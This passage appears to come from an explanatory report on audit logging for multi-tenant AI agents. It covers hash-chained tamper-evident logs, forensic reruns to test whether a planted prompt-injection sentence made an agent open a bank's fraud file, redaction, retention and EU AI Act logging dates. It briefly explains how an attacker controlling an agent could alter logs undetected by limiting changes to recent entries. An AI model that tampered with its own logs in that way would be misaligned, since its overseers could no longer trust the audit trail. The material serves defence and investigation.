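If an agent could choose its own trace identifier, it could attach its actions to another tenant's task, so the gateway should discard any identifier the agent sends and add the correct one. If an outside provider doesn't store the company's identifier, the company should save the provider's request number.

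The log belongs in a separate account that the agent's execution role can't access, so that an attacker who controls the agent can't change the log or turn it off. Bedrock delivers its logs only to storage in the same account and region, so the company has to copy them to the separate account promptly.

Chaining makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. Let rₙ be record number n and H the hash function. The log stores with each record the value

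hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ),

where ‖ means that the two values are joined together. If someone later removes the fraud file's name from record 6, h₆ no longer matches the record. Calculating a new h₆ then makes h₇ wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash. To make such a rewrite detectable, the coding company could send the latest hash to the bank every hour. An attacker could then escape detection only by limiting changes to entries written since the last hash was sent. If each tenant has its own chain, the bank can check its log without seeing the retailer's. But chaining can't show that an entry was true when a component wrote it, or that the component recorded everything.

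### Why replaying the prompt is not enough

If investigators have only the saved prompt, rerunning it often will not reproduce the agent's original actions. Identical inputs may lead to different actions, which Baig and colleagues include in their definition of a stochastic deputy. Other users' requests can change a model's answer even at temperature zero. The provider may also have withdrawn the model version, and someone may have edited the bug report or the database since the original run.

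If the agent opens the fraud file in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it won't open the file in any of 50 replays. Failing to reproduce the action therefore doesn't prove that the agent didn't take it, and reproducing it shows only that the agent could have.

A company has to keep the model's full input, settings and outputs, along with every tool result, so that an investigator can read what happened without rerunning anything. 최 (2026), in *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입*, describes an AWS feature that keeps this kind of record for agents that operate desktop programs. It saves the screen just before each action and stores the recording in the customer's own storage, and the work log identifies both the user and the agent. It also produces an AI-written summary, which is convenient but weaker evidence than the images.

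Saved inputs also make reruns more useful. The investigator can run the agent 50 times with the planted sentence and 50 times without it. If the agent asks for the fraud file in 20 of the runs with the sentence and none of the runs without it, the sentence is very probably the cause. These runs should use the saved tool results instead of live tools, so they don't repeat the harm. If the agent makes a call that the original run didn't, there is no saved result to return, so the run has to stop.

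If 100 agents each perform 200 tasks a day, with ten model calls per task and 100 kilobytes of text per call, keeping all this takes the company 20 gigabytes of storage a day. Agents resend most of their context with each call, so storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash would eliminate much of that.

### Keeping logs from becoming a leak

A log detailed enough for an investigation contains source code, customers' records and perhaps passwords. Using separate models and data stores doesn't remove the risk of this data leaking through the log, and Zhang and colleagues list logging and monitoring systems as a remaining risk in their design. Copying the fraud file into a log that the payments team can search would repeat the original leak.

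Bedrock's log covers a whole AWS account in a region, so if the coding company uses one account, the bank's and the retailer's prompts go into the same log. The company can open an account for each customer or sort the entries into separate stores as they arrive. The fraud team's text also needs tighter access than the rest of the bank's store. Most staff need only the time, the agent and the outcome, so the company can keep the full text separately and open it only for an investigation. AWS offers a template that sets up logging with an encryption key and a separate store for access records, which help show who has read the logs.

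A model customised on logs can also expose one tenant's data to another. AWS's *InvocationLogsConfig* describes a setting that uses Bedrock's logs to customise a model. If the coding company used every customer's logs, the model might repeat the bank's code to the retailer. The setting can filter logs by tag, so the company could tag them by tenant and use only one customer's logs, but both the tags and the filter are optional.

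Software should remove passwords and keys before it writes a log entry, because a secret that reaches the log may also reach its backups. It can replace each secret with a keyed hash, which still shows whether two entries involved the same one. An unkeyed hash isn't safe for a card number, since an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match.

Redaction works best at a single point that all data passes through. Baig and colleagues masked contact details in the one function that sends out tool results. In a random sample of 500 records, every phone number was masked and no email address remained. The function finds contact details by column name, so it would miss a phone number in a column called "notes". It would also miss contact details in free text, including most prompts. Redaction that is too broad may delete the planted sentence that the investigator needs.

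Retention limits reduce what a thief can take. Zhang and colleagues propose encrypting a document with a key calculated from a secret seed, a time window and a session number, to make any logged copy unreadable once the window closes. But anyone who still has those three values can recalculate the key and read the copy. The model also has to read the document in plain text, so a log of its input would contain that text.

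A more practical method is to encrypt each tenant's log with a new key every month and destroy the key when the retention period ends. If the company calculates its hash chain from the encrypted entries, it can still verify the chain after the text becomes unreadable. The retention period has to be long enough for someone to discover a problem. The bank's fraud team noticed the leak after a week, so a log kept for only three days would have been useless.

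### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Article 12 sets out what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring how the system works, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields they must contain. Under Article 19, a provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 sets a similar minimum for companies that use the system. A log could meet these rules and still omit which agent acted and who delegated the work to it.

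These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

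AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the 2027 date, and Leaseurope, a trade association, gives both dates. Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty* reports that Michael Cooper, AGLedger's founder, thinks the logging and retention duties were delayed with the other rules but did not change in substance.

According to the National Law Review, Annex III covers AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that repairs the bank's card form would not normally be on that list. If the bank used an agent to assess people's loan applications, the duties would probably apply from December 2027, and 90 days would then be too short a time to keep the agent's logs.
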